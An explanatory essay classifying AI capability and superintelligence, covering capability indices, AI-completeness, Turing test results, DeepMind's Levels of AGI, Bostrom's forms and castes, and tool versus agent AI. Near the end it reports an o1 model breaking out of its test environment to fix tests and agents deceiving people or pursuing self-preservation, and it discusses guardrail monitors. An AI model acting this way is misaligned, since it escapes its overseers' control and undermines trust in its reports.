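A single scale no longer works once people are compared with models. Most people do almost perfectly on simple visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single ranking fits both results. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* (2026) therefore gives each test-taker four scores, which predict held-out results much better than a single score does.

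As of late August, the best models probably ranked above every group of people, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge. On one set of difficult science questions, the best model scored 94.6% and experts in the field scored 81.2%. On long computer tasks the models had only just reached the level of a skilled generalist, and on abstract puzzles they were still behind experts. The puzzle result may be out of date, since OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result a few days later, but that result compares the model with ordinary people, not experts. The estimates are also uncertain, because only 6% of the possible test results existed and four of the ten runs of the analysis placed the human groups differently.

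Knowing when not to guess is a clearer case of an ability that doesn't rise with the rest. Most tests don't penalise wrong answers, and Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out that this rewards models for attempting every question. Its own test of factual knowledge subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and doesn't penalise a model for admitting that it doesn't know. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly.

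Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% right and a net score of 67. It must therefore have got about 12% wrong, out of the 21% it didn't answer correctly, which means it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time when it doesn't have the right one. That rate is 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is second in Artificial Analysis' overall index and leads its test of scientific research tasks. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is third with 8%.

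Knowledge and guessing can also change separately. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. (The company has since replaced some of the questions, so the 51% isn't comparable with the later model's 59%.)

It is debatable whether guessing shows a lack of intelligence. Recognising that one doesn't know something is an ability, but saying so is partly a habit. In an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, a clever student would guess whenever they didn't know the answer. Whatever the reason for it, guessing causes the same problem for a user who needs to rely on the answers.

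### Better on nearly every axis

Superintelligence can be defined without measuring intelligence on a single scale. Bostrom defines it as a machine doing much better than people in virtually all domains, which can be checked one domain at a time. If a machine beats the best people at bridge design, diagnosis, negotiation and nearly everything else, there is no need to weigh one skill against another. By the same reasoning, people are well above squirrels, even though squirrels are better at finding buried nuts.

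Being ahead on every task is harder than having a high average. No current model is ahead of people on every task, and neither of the two leading models is that far ahead of the other. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on physics reasoning and factual knowledge, while Artificial Analysis has Astra ahead on research tasks, robotics (79 to 75) and building interactive 3D scenes.

Someone still has to list the abilities to compare, and the list affects the result. Suppose a machine beats people at nine out of ten abilities, or 90%, and loses only at dealing with people. If a critic splits dealing with people into comforting, teaching, negotiating, managing, interviewing and making friends, and the machine loses at all six, the same machine now wins at nine out of fifteen, or 60%.

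Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" also requires measuring the machine's lead on each axis. Some axes have natural units, such as days to finish a project, but it is much less clear what it would mean to be twice as good at negotiating.

This reply is not enough to support claims about growth. Good's intelligence explosion depends on one ability, designing better machines, and a machine could improve enormously at that without becoming a better negotiator. In Epoch AI's deep world, its other abilities would rise as well, while in the contingent world somebody, perhaps the machine itself, would have to work on each one separately.

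## Classification by capability: hard problems and levels

Measuring every ability of a machine is slow, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. One is to find a single problem so hard that only a generally intelligent machine could solve it. Another is to sort machines into a few broad levels. Both work less well for machines with very uneven abilities.

### AI-complete problems

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s. People mostly use it loosely, according to the Alignment Forum's *AI complete*, for a problem that seems about as hard as building a human-level machine. Roman Yampolskiy tried to make the term exact in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012) by modelling it on NP-completeness, a central idea in the theory of computing.

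NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. For example, a school may need to fit its exams into five time slots so that no pupil has two at once. A computer can easily check a finished timetable, but it may need a very long search to find one that works.

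A couple who want to seat their wedding guests at five large tables, with no two enemies together, face the same problem. Each guest corresponds to an exam, each table to a time slot, and each pair of enemies to two exams that share a pupil. Anyone with a timetabling program could translate the guest list into exams, run the program and read off the seating plan. Computer scientists call such a translation a reduction. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

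Yampolskiy replaces "a computer can check the answer quickly" with "a human mind can solve it". His "human oracle" is an imaginary function that takes in a string of text and returns the answer people would give. In one version it has every mental ability that any person has, and in another it gives people's average answer. He then defines three terms:

- An *AI problem* is one that the human oracle can solve.
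- An *AI-complete* problem is an AI problem to which every other AI problem reduces in polynomial time.
- An *AI-hard* problem is one to which some AI-complete problem reduces. It is at least as hard as the AI-complete problems, and people may be unable to solve it.

He argues that the Turing test is AI-complete. People can pass it, so it is an AI problem. Any other AI problem has an input and an answer that somebody can write as text, so a judge can type the input as a question. A machine that could handle every possible question could therefore solve every AI problem.

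Yampolskiy reduces the Turing test to programming. Suppose somebody has a machine that can write any program from a description in plain English. They can pass a Turing test by adding a short script. When the judge types a remark, the script asks the machine for a program that replies to it as an average person would. The script then runs that program and sends the output to the judge. The script's own work takes almost no time, so programming is at least as hard as the Turing test. Yampolskiy classes programming as AI-hard rather than AI-complete because some assignments are beyond people. His example of such an assignment, "Write a program to pass Turing Test", seems more achievable now than it did in 2012.

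Chess doesn't qualify, because a judge's question would have to be encoded as a chess position, and most questions are too long to fit. Each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so a position can encode at most 64 × log₂ 13 ≈ 237 bits, or about 30 characters of text.

The analogy with NP is looser than it appears from the definitions. Polynomial time describes how effort grows as problems get larger without limit, but the size of problem a person can handle is limited by how much they can read in a lifetime. The set of AI problems also changes with human knowledge. Nobody could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 1950, but Andrew Wiles had proved it by 1995, so under Yampolskiy's definition it became an AI problem between those dates.

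### A machine that passes the Turing test

Yampolskiy hoped that AI-complete problems would be a good test of whether a machine had reached human level. The Turing test was his first example, and machines now pass at least a short version of it.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games with two groups, undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and paid volunteers online. In each game, a judge spent five minutes exchanging typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then had to say which was the person. Some of the models received a "persona" prompt to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

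| System | Persona prompt | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

A judge who couldn't tell the machine from the human would pick the machine as the human half the time. Judges picked GPT-4.5 with a persona far more often than they picked the real human. In an earlier study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), judges talked to one partner at a time. They called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people human 67% of the time.

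Hardly anyone concluded from the 73% that GPT-4.5 was generally intelligent. *RogueAI* (2026) observes that language models now routinely pass casual imitation games and that few researchers count this as evidence of intelligence. The test used to look impressive because fluent, relevant text was a rare sign of a mind, but such text is now easy to produce. *RogueAI* proposes a different game, in which two language models talk, one of them told to deceive, and a person tries to work out which one.

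The results in the table are good evidence that the five-minute test doesn't measure intelligence. Although GPT-4o can do far more than ELIZA, which mostly turns a person's own words back into questions, judges picked it as the human slightly less often. Changing only the prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won partly by making mistakes as a person would. He thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

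### Whether the result refutes the theory

The study does not refute the claim that the Turing test is AI-complete, because the claim covers the test's hardest cases and five minutes of small talk is probably an easy one. Similarly, timetabling in general is NP-complete, but a timetable with few clashes is easy to find. Refuting the claim would require a machine that passed every possible version of the test and still failed at something people can do.

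A longer test might be harder to pass, but there is some evidence that length alone makes little difference. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the journal version of the work, reports a separate replication in which judges had 15 minutes and three systems achieved a pass rate of at least 50%. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to distinguish genuine human discussions from ones generated by language models. They succeeded 61% of the time, and the length of the discussion had no significant effect. This is weaker evidence, because people reading a finished discussion can't question the participants.

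The bigger problem is that Yampolskiy's argument equates a human-like answer with a correct one. If a judge asks for a proof of a difficult theorem, the best mathematician alive might supply one, but most people would say they have no idea. A machine that says the same will pass without solving the problem, so the reduction fails for everything that only experts can do.

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), which Yampolskiy co-wrote, points out that designers must deliberately limit a very capable machine if it is to pass as human, since instant answers to hard sums would give it away. The paper argues that specifying the limits of human thinking is itself AI-hard, because a machine with that specification would know which questions a person could answer in the time available, and how. The persona result suggests that a rough imitation of those limits does much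 to convince ordinary judges.

One could repair the argument by requiring the machine to answer every question as well as the best person in that field. The argument would then hold almost by definition, because the test would contain every problem people can solve. But nobody could administer the whole test, and anyone who uses part of it has to choose the tasks, as with every other definition of AGI. AI-completeness is still useful as a warning that a problem may require much more than it seems to, but it has not supplied a single problem that testers can use to recognise general intelligence.

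### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Levels are a less demanding way to classify systems, since they need only put them in a rough order. The best-known scheme is Levels of AGI, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. They took the idea partly from the standard levels of driving automation, which run from no automation to a car that needs no driver. The scheme has two main measures, quoted in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*. Performance is the "depth" of a system's abilities compared with people's on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level.

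| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through a website |
| 1: Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | Chatbots of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Image generators | None in 2023 |
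| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold | None in 2023; this would be superintelligence |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so a translation program is compared with people who know both languages. A general system has to reach the percentile on most tasks. According to Aguilera Briones, the Competent level matches most earlier ideas of AGI.

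DeepMind treats autonomy as a separate axis with six levels. At the lowest, people do everything themselves. At the next five, the AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally an agent that works alone. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people decide how much to delegate. A novelist who asks GPT-6.2 Astra to check her spelling is using it as a tool, however capable it is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, instead treat autonomy as the system's own capacity to operate without guidance. An inspector needs their meaning to study what a system could do if people let it, and DeepMind's to study how people use it.

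The top level requires much less than the other definitions of superintelligence. A machine slightly better than the best person at every task would qualify, but Chalmers would call it only AI+, and it could fall far short of the bar in DeepMind's own 2026 report. Percentiles can't express a larger margin because they stop at outperforming 100% of people.

### Placing current systems

The scheme places AlphaFold at Superhuman Narrow, but nobody predicts a protein's shape by looking at its sequence, so beating every person at this task is not hard. Calculator software also beats every person at arithmetic, yet it sits at level 0 because the scheme doesn't count it as AI. A system's ranking therefore depends on a prior decision about what AI is.

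GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to place. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones reports that the scheme rates the leading language models as Emerging. That now seems too low for mathematics, given GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score. But there is little evidence that Astra matches an ordinary adult, let alone a skilled one, at remembering things from one week to the next, and it still often guesses when it lacks a fact. The same argument applies to Claude Fable 5.2, which has a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses.

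It is also unclear what to count as the system in the case of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents. A single agent, ten thousand agents working together, and ten thousand agents with staff who pass ideas between them might belong at different levels. One proof is not enough to tell whether the group is a narrow system for mathematics or a general system that was being used for mathematics.

Better data would make levels easier to assign. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes Levels of AGI as a first step and criticizes existing tests for neither covering the full breadth of human thinking nor including robust comparisons with people. Without human scores, anyone who assigns a level has to guess the percentiles.

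The word "most" would be ambiguous even with perfect data. Suppose a machine performs at the 99th percentile on six of ten tasks and at the 10th percentile on the other four. If "most" means at least six tasks, the machine reaches Virtuoso, the highest level below superintelligence. If "most" means at least seven, it falls below Competent to Emerging. No reading of "most" puts it at either of the two levels in between. A machine at the 60th percentile on all ten tasks would be Competent on any reading.

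Classifying systems by level works well only when a system's performance on one task predicts its performance on the rest, so systems with uneven abilities are hard to place. Yampolskiy drew the abilities of people, animals and computers as overlapping circles, with none inside another, so no single ranking of the three is right for every problem. Performance also varies within single abilities. Lassiter and Bent describe research on spatial reasoning which found that agents trained at one scale, such as stitching a wound, fail at another, such as planning a city.

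Hendrycks and colleagues add that developers can use a model's strength to hide a weakness, which they call a "capability contortion". For example, a model that can't form lasting memories can instead reread a very long record of its earlier work. This works for an afternoon, but over weeks it takes a lot of computation and becomes unreliable. The model would therefore pass an afternoon-long test of memory even though it can't form lasting memories.

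### Other ladders

OpenAI's ladder, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024, has five stages: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as a highly educated person, agents that act for a user, "innovators" that help to invent things, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. The stages describe jobs, so they are easy to understand and don't require calculating percentiles. But AI doesn't have to reach them in order. The Navier–Stokes agents did something most people would call innovation, and ten thousand of them working in groups looked a bit like an organisation. Yet models of the same generation still make up facts, a failing at the chatbot stage.

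*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, treats generality as a matter of degree and grades it separately from other properties, such as autonomy, instead of combining them into one level. A regulator can then see that one system is very autonomous and fairly narrow while another is the reverse. The drawback is that these profiles don't give a single ranking. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that generality isn't enough by itself for a technology to transform society. The technology must keep improving, spread throughout the economy, and lead to other inventions that make it more useful.

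*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* objects that most such ladders are only descriptive, and attaches numbers to the steps of its own. The scale, named after Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by how much energy they can use, runs from AAI-0 (fixed automation) to AAI-4 (full AGI) and AAI-5 (superintelligence). It scores a system from 0 to 1 on each of ten axes, including planning, memory and coordination, and the overall index C is a weighted geometric mean of these scores. To reach AAI-4, a system needs at least 0.90 for planning and 0.85 for memory, among other requirements.

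The scale also measures how well a system improves itself:

κ = (change in C) / (resources the system spent)

If a system spends $30,000 and its index rises from 0.50 to 0.53, κ is 0.01 per $10,000. AAI-2 requires κ to stay above zero for at least a week in one field. During that week the system must also, without human repairs, keep at least 80% of its index while the websites and software around it change.

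The highest level, AAI-5, requires the superhuman margin over groups of experts discussed earlier. Even a tiny lead can meet this requirement if there are enough tasks.

Numbers make the scale precise, but some give odd results. The index is a geometric mean, so a zero on any axis makes it zero, and one of the axes is self-revision, which covers changes a system makes to itself. AAI-0 and AAI-1 both have zero on that axis by definition. The index is therefore zero for a simple office script, a good AI assistant, and a machine that beats every expert at everything but never modifies itself. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), a follow-up published the next month, replaces the index with a list of worst-case scores, one for each family of tasks, which shows an uneven profile better. It also changes the labels, so AAI-2, which had meant a self-improving system, now covers a capable assistant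 with a short memory.

The original paper includes a theorem that an AAI-3 system, or "baby AGI", will reach superintelligence in a finite time. The theorem is correct given its assumptions, but its conclusion follows almost immediately from them. One assumption is that any axis below its required score rises by at least some fixed amount for each unit of resources. If planning has to rise from 0.70 to 0.90 and gains at least 0.01 per unit, it will get there within 20 units. People who disagree about superintelligence want to know whether real systems keep improving like that or stall at, say, 0.85. The paper contains no measurements of real systems, and it leaves the test tasks to later work.

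*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a single line of work, AI research. Its first milestone is a superhuman coder, which can do any programming task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but is much faster and cheap enough to run in many copies. Next comes a superhuman AI researcher, which can also do the rest of AI research, including choosing which experiments to run. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is far better at AI research than the best person. The last is superintelligence, which is far better than the best person at every cognitive task.

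A jagged profile matters less for the first three milestones because they concern one profession. A system can be a superhuman coder even if it can't follow the plot of a film. The order also makes sense, since coding is part of research. The last step is different in kind because it goes from one profession to everything. A system might get there by researching its own weaknesses one after another, but that is a prediction that the definitions alone don't support.

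### Naming types instead of levels

Hendrycks and colleagues also list seven types of AI that matter strategically, some of which can arrive before or after AGI. Three are defined by a dangerous ability: one could create a pandemic, one could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids, and one could keep itself running indefinitely, obtain resources and defend itself. The other four are AGI, superintelligence, recursive AI and replacement AI.

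*Recursive AI* can carry out the whole process of AI research and development without human input and produce markedly more advanced systems. It could arrive before AGI, because AI research doesn't require everything that a well-educated adult can do. For example, keeping a musical beat earns points towards the AGI score but would hardly help anyone design a better training method. It could also arrive later, if the abilities AI still lacked were ones that research depends on, such as learning from months of failed experiments.

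*Replacement AI* does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, which makes human labour economically obsolete. Because these include physical tasks, it requires capable robots as well as a capable mind. A superintelligence that cost a million dollars an hour to run would be too expensive to replace most plumbers. A collection of cheap, specialised machines might in principle replace most workers even if none of them were an AGI.

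This approach suits jagged systems better than a ladder does, because a government worried about pandemics can test for the relevant ability without deciding how intelligent the system is overall. Each type's definition still contains a vague term, such as "markedly" or "almost all". The test for recursive AI, at least, is easy to describe. Evaluators would give the system a laboratory's computers and budget, keep the human researchers out, and compare the next model with the last one.

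## Classification by architecture: forms, roles and possible minds

Two machines can reach the same level of ability in different ways. One might be a single program that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, and the other a thousand programs that think at human speed. They would fail at different tasks, and people would have to control them differently. Some writers therefore classify superintelligences by how they are built, or by the job their owners give them.

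### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. *Superintelligence 5* compares the three forms to a baker improving by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

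Bostrom's simplest example of speed is an emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain, on fast hardware. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes the passage. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, it could watch the cup fall for several hours. (That is a little generous. A cup falls from table height in about 0.4 seconds, which would seem like just over an hour.)

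Bostrom illustrates the collective form with MegaEarth, an imagined planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in 10 billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have about 700,000 of them alive at once. In 1998, Bostrom excluded the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence because it isn't an intellect. His 2014 definition no longer requires an intellect, but today's scientific community still doesn't qualify, because a superintelligence must far outperform every existing system, and that community is one of them.

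A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* doubts that adding people helps this much. The world may have 1,000 times as many composers as in the eighteenth century, but it doesn't have 1,000 Mozarts. He thinks attention is the limit, because each scientist can read only so many papers, however many the others write. Most of the extra work never spreads, so nearly every genius on MegaEarth would be unknown to nearly all the others.

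Quality superintelligence is the hardest form to picture, because nobody has met a mind much better than the best human one. Bostrom points out that elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains, yet these animals can't plan far ahead or use complex language. The difference must come partly from how the human brain is organised. He also mentions people with amusia, who can't recognise a simple tune but otherwise think normally. All of humanity may lack other talents in the same way, and a machine that had them could solve problems that no number of people could.

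### Where speed and numbers stop helping

Faster thinking shortens only the part of a job that consists of thinking. Engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for this:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

Here f is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and k is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of thinking and six of waiting for cell cultures, animals and patients. For a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster, f is 0.4 and k is 10,000. The thinking would take three and a half hours, but the project would still take six years, so the overall speed-up is only 1.67.

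A simulation can sometimes replace the waiting. Genewein and colleagues note that it must be precise enough, which it may not be for weather, living organisms, economies or societies. A cleverer researcher might also need fewer experiments, though that advantage comes from quality rather than speed.

Adding workers fails in a different case, when each step depends on the result of the one before. A novelist, for example, can't write the last chapter until she knows what happens in the middle. The same formula applies, with k as the number of workers. If a fifth of a job has to happen in sequence, ten thousand workers finish it at most five times as fast as one worker, even if they spend no time communicating. A faster mind avoids this limit because it speeds up every step in the sequence.

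*Superintelligence 5* argues from this that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, by working through the parts one at a time. The most likely exception is work that benefits from a mix of backgrounds, though a fast mind could try several approaches in turn.

Speed and size can also conflict. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth, which would seem like 18 hours to a mind running a million times faster than a person. A very fast collective would therefore need its members close together, ideally in one building.

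Neither speed nor numbers help with a task that is beyond every member of the group. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce *In Search of Lost Time*.

### Whether each form could produce the others

Bostrom claims that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so he considers them equal in what they can do indirectly, even though their direct abilities differ.

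This is easy to believe of a quality superintelligence, which could presumably design faster chips and run copies of itself. The other direction is less certain, because a crowd of ordinary minds, or one ordinary mind running very fast, can build a cleverer mind only if ordinary minds can do so at all. Vinge's speeded-up dog would never design a human brain, however long it had. Bostrom's claim therefore depends on people, unlike the dog, being able to design a mind cleverer than their own. He accepts this, and puts present-day humanity in the same class as the superintelligences only if people can eventually create some form of superintelligence.

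There is decent evidence that they can, because designers don't need to understand a mind to produce it. Evolution produced human brains without understanding anything. AI companies train large models to gain new abilities, often without knowing in advance what those abilities will be. A fast or numerous group could run the same kind of search for much longer than people have.

"Eventually" could mean a long time. A fast mind that needed a new kind of chip, for example, would have to wait for somebody to build the factory. For anyone worried about the first year after a superintelligence appears, what it can do directly matters more than what it could do eventually.

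### The advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve. Most of these advantages contribute mainly to one of Bostrom's forms, though Genewein and colleagues don't make this connection.

| Advantage | What it allows | Form it mainly helps |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds | Speed |
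| Internal processing speed | Faster reasoning, or more reasoning in parallel | Speed |
| Memory | Keeping far more in mind at once, and memorising much of the internet | Quality |
| Change of hardware | Moving to a better computer, perhaps while running | Speed |
| Exact copying | Duplicating a program together with everything it has learned | Collective |
| Shared experience | Learning from what other copies have done | Collective |

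Copying is probably the biggest departure from human life. A hospital needs many years to train one surgeon. If the surgeon were a program, the hospital could have a thousand by the next morning, each with the same training and memories of past operations, and could switch them off once no patients were waiting. Shared experience also partly solves MegaEarth's problem with attention, since copies of one model can pool what they learn without reading each other's papers.

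Sharing has limits, though. Genewein and colleagues caution that watching someone else act may not be enough to learn how to act. For example, a program that studies recordings of a doctor might learn that she often orders a scan, but not what she noticed in the patient that made her order it.

They also report the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication has been good for people. Because people can take in and pass on so little, they have to summarise the world in simple concepts. A machine that can take in everything may never need to do this, so it may not learn how.

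Hardware figures can exaggerate how fast an AI system works. *Superintelligence 5* repeats Bostrom's estimate that computer components are ten million times faster than neurons. But a brain uses billions of neurons at once, and a language model needs an enormous number of operations to produce one word. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, each agent produced text roughly twelve times as fast as a person talks. By that crude measure, the run falls well short of Bostrom's speed form, which requires a factor of at least a hundred, though it is a good example of collective size.

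### Four pathways to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: scaling, new algorithms, cooperation among many AGIs, and recursive improvement. They expect progress on several pathways at once, and they expect advances on one to help the others.

Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. It is the only pathway with enough history for forecasters to extrapolate. More computing power doesn't necessarily make a machine more intelligent, because brute-force search fails at almost everything except toy problems. Even in chess, the big gains came from searching more selectively. But more computing power could also run millions or billions of human-level systems, each far faster than today's. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence. In Bostrom's terms, it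 would combine speed and collective superintelligence, with no improvement in quality.

New algorithms could improve quality directly. For example, a method that let a model keep learning safely after training would close one of the most obvious gaps in its abilities. Such breakthroughs are nearly impossible to forecast, so this pathway is the hardest to put a date on.

Cooperation might work better among AGIs than among people. The head of a company with 50,000 employees can't talk to all of them, so companies have layers of managers who pass on summaries. An AGI in the same job could talk to everyone. But human groups gain both from dividing up the work and from having members who know different things, and a group of AGIs that are all copies of the same model may get only the first benefit.

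Recursive improvement can happen in three ways. AI can write better code and design better chips for the next generation of AI. It can also produce training data for that generation, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go from its own games. Finally, a group of AI systems can divide up its work more efficiently and use the freed resources to add members. Predictions about whether these loops would speed up or stall depend on growth models whose assumptions are disputed. Genewein and colleagues suspect that a shortage of good tests may be one of the main obstacles, since a system can't keep improving without a way to tell which changes are improvements.

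### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The forms describe what a superintelligence consists of. Bostrom also sorted superintelligences by role, into castes, which *Superintelligence 15*, from the same online reading group, summarises. The castes are easiest to tell apart when each is given the same job, such as managing a country's electricity grid.

- An oracle only answers questions. The grid's managers might ask it where to build the next power line.
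- A genie carries out a command and then waits for another. They might tell it to cut this winter's power failures by half.
- A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of goals that may be very long-term. It would run the grid indefinitely, without waiting for instructions.
- A tool isn't designed to pursue goals at all. It might be a program that calculates the load on each line and displays it.

*Superintelligence 15* points out that an AI working independently in an office, with no wish to rule anything, would also be a "sovereign".

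Bostrom argues that the castes have much the same ultimate abilities, because each can imitate the others. A genie told only to answer questions is an oracle, and an oracle can describe the steps a genie would take for people to carry out. The choice of caste therefore matters mainly for control. *Superintelligence 15* suggests comparing the castes on two scales: how far a system pursues goals, and how much say people have while it works.

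Giving people more say over what a system does doesn't always protect them much. A genie could describe its plan for the grid before acting, but it would have to leave out nearly all the details. If it doesn't know which details people care about, it may leave out the one that would have made them refuse.

The line between tools and agents is also disputed. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his example of a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, replies that Google Maps does act on the world through the drivers who follow it, since traffic changes when thousands of them take the same short cut.

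Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made a related objection to oracles. He argued that answering a hard question requires choosing what to find out and which lines of thought to follow, so an oracle needs something like goals to direct its own thinking. This shows that an oracle must do some planning, but not that its planning must extend to the outside world, which is the kind of planning that worries people.

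### Superintelligence as a collection of services

Bostrom's castes are all roles for a single system, which might answer questions, obey or rule. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler argued that there might never be such a system. He expected AI to develop as a growing range of services, each doing a bounded task. Eventually the services would cover practically every task at a superhuman level, including developing new services. He called this "comprehensive AI services".

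Drexler argues that a system can have very broad knowledge and still perform a very narrow task. His main example is translation. A superhuman translator would need to know a great deal of psychology, history and chemistry, because books are about those subjects, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. The task ends when the translation is finished, and it doesn't require the system to have long-term plans.

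Drexler applied the same idea to recursive improvement. AI research consists of tasks such as suggesting a design, testing it and studying feedback from users. If AI can speed up all human tasks, it can also speed up these, with different programs doing different ones. AI technology would then improve faster and faster without any program rewriting itself. He thought self-modifying agents would be harder to develop than services and would add nothing of unique value, so companies would have little reason to build them.

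He didn't claim this would be safe. Services could help people do harm and make it easier to build a dangerous agent.

Whether such a collection of services would be a superintelligence depends on the definition. It might pass a test based on results, such as DeepMind's comparison with tens of thousands of experts. It fits badly with Bostrom's definition, which requires an "intellect", because a collection of services isn't obviously one.

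### Why companies build agents

Gwern's essay argues that agents will beat tools commercially, partly because of Amdahl's law. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make a decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of decisions. A rival program without a supervisor doesn't have this limit.

"Advanced chess", in which people played with the help of programs, followed this pattern. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the human's job was to pick from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

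The essay also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think will learn more from the same resources. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because an agent can choose not to act. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, but people who prefer tools worry that it may not have.

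*Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool AI might become an agent. Someone asks it for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most capable thing its owner has. The best plan may therefore be to let the AI act, and an owner who refuses would have to accept a worse one.

Examples from 2026 support the commercial argument. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI converted Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. AI systems also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs. A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 2,500 hours, more than a working year, to check a program the size of Bun. A company that required human approval for every line would lose most of the benefit.

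These jobs are weaker evidence against Drexler than they seem, because he always expected some services to take the form of agents. Converting a program is a task with a clear end, and in Bostrom's terms the systems that did it were genies. Drexler denied that anyone would gain from an agent with open-ended goals, and these jobs don't test that claim. His prediction that broad abilities would come from combining many focused systems has held up less well, since the same general-purpose model can now work on a theorem, a spreadsheet and a letter.

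Giving an AI a bounded task also doesn't guarantee that it will stay within the limits its developers set. *Aren’t AIs just tools?* describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests, a small task with a definite end. If training for results tends to produce this behaviour, giving AI small jobs will provide less safety than Drexler hoped.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argue that companies building AI agents should take a different approach. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites experiments in which agents deceived people or pursued goals nobody had given them, such as self-preservation. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would not be an agent. Researchers could use it to speed up their work, including work on AI safety. It could also serve as a guardrail for other people's agents, for example by estimating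 the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

The guardrail largely avoids the problem of slow supervisors, because software can check actions much faster than a person can. But it would have to predict the effects of actions well enough to catch a clever agent, so it might need to be about as capable as that agent. Gwern's argument about learning is more of a problem for the research role, because a scientist who relies on others to choose experiments will probably learn more slowly than one who chooses them. Bengio and his colleagues would presumably accept slower learning, but a company racing its competitors might not.

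### General intelligence spread over many systems

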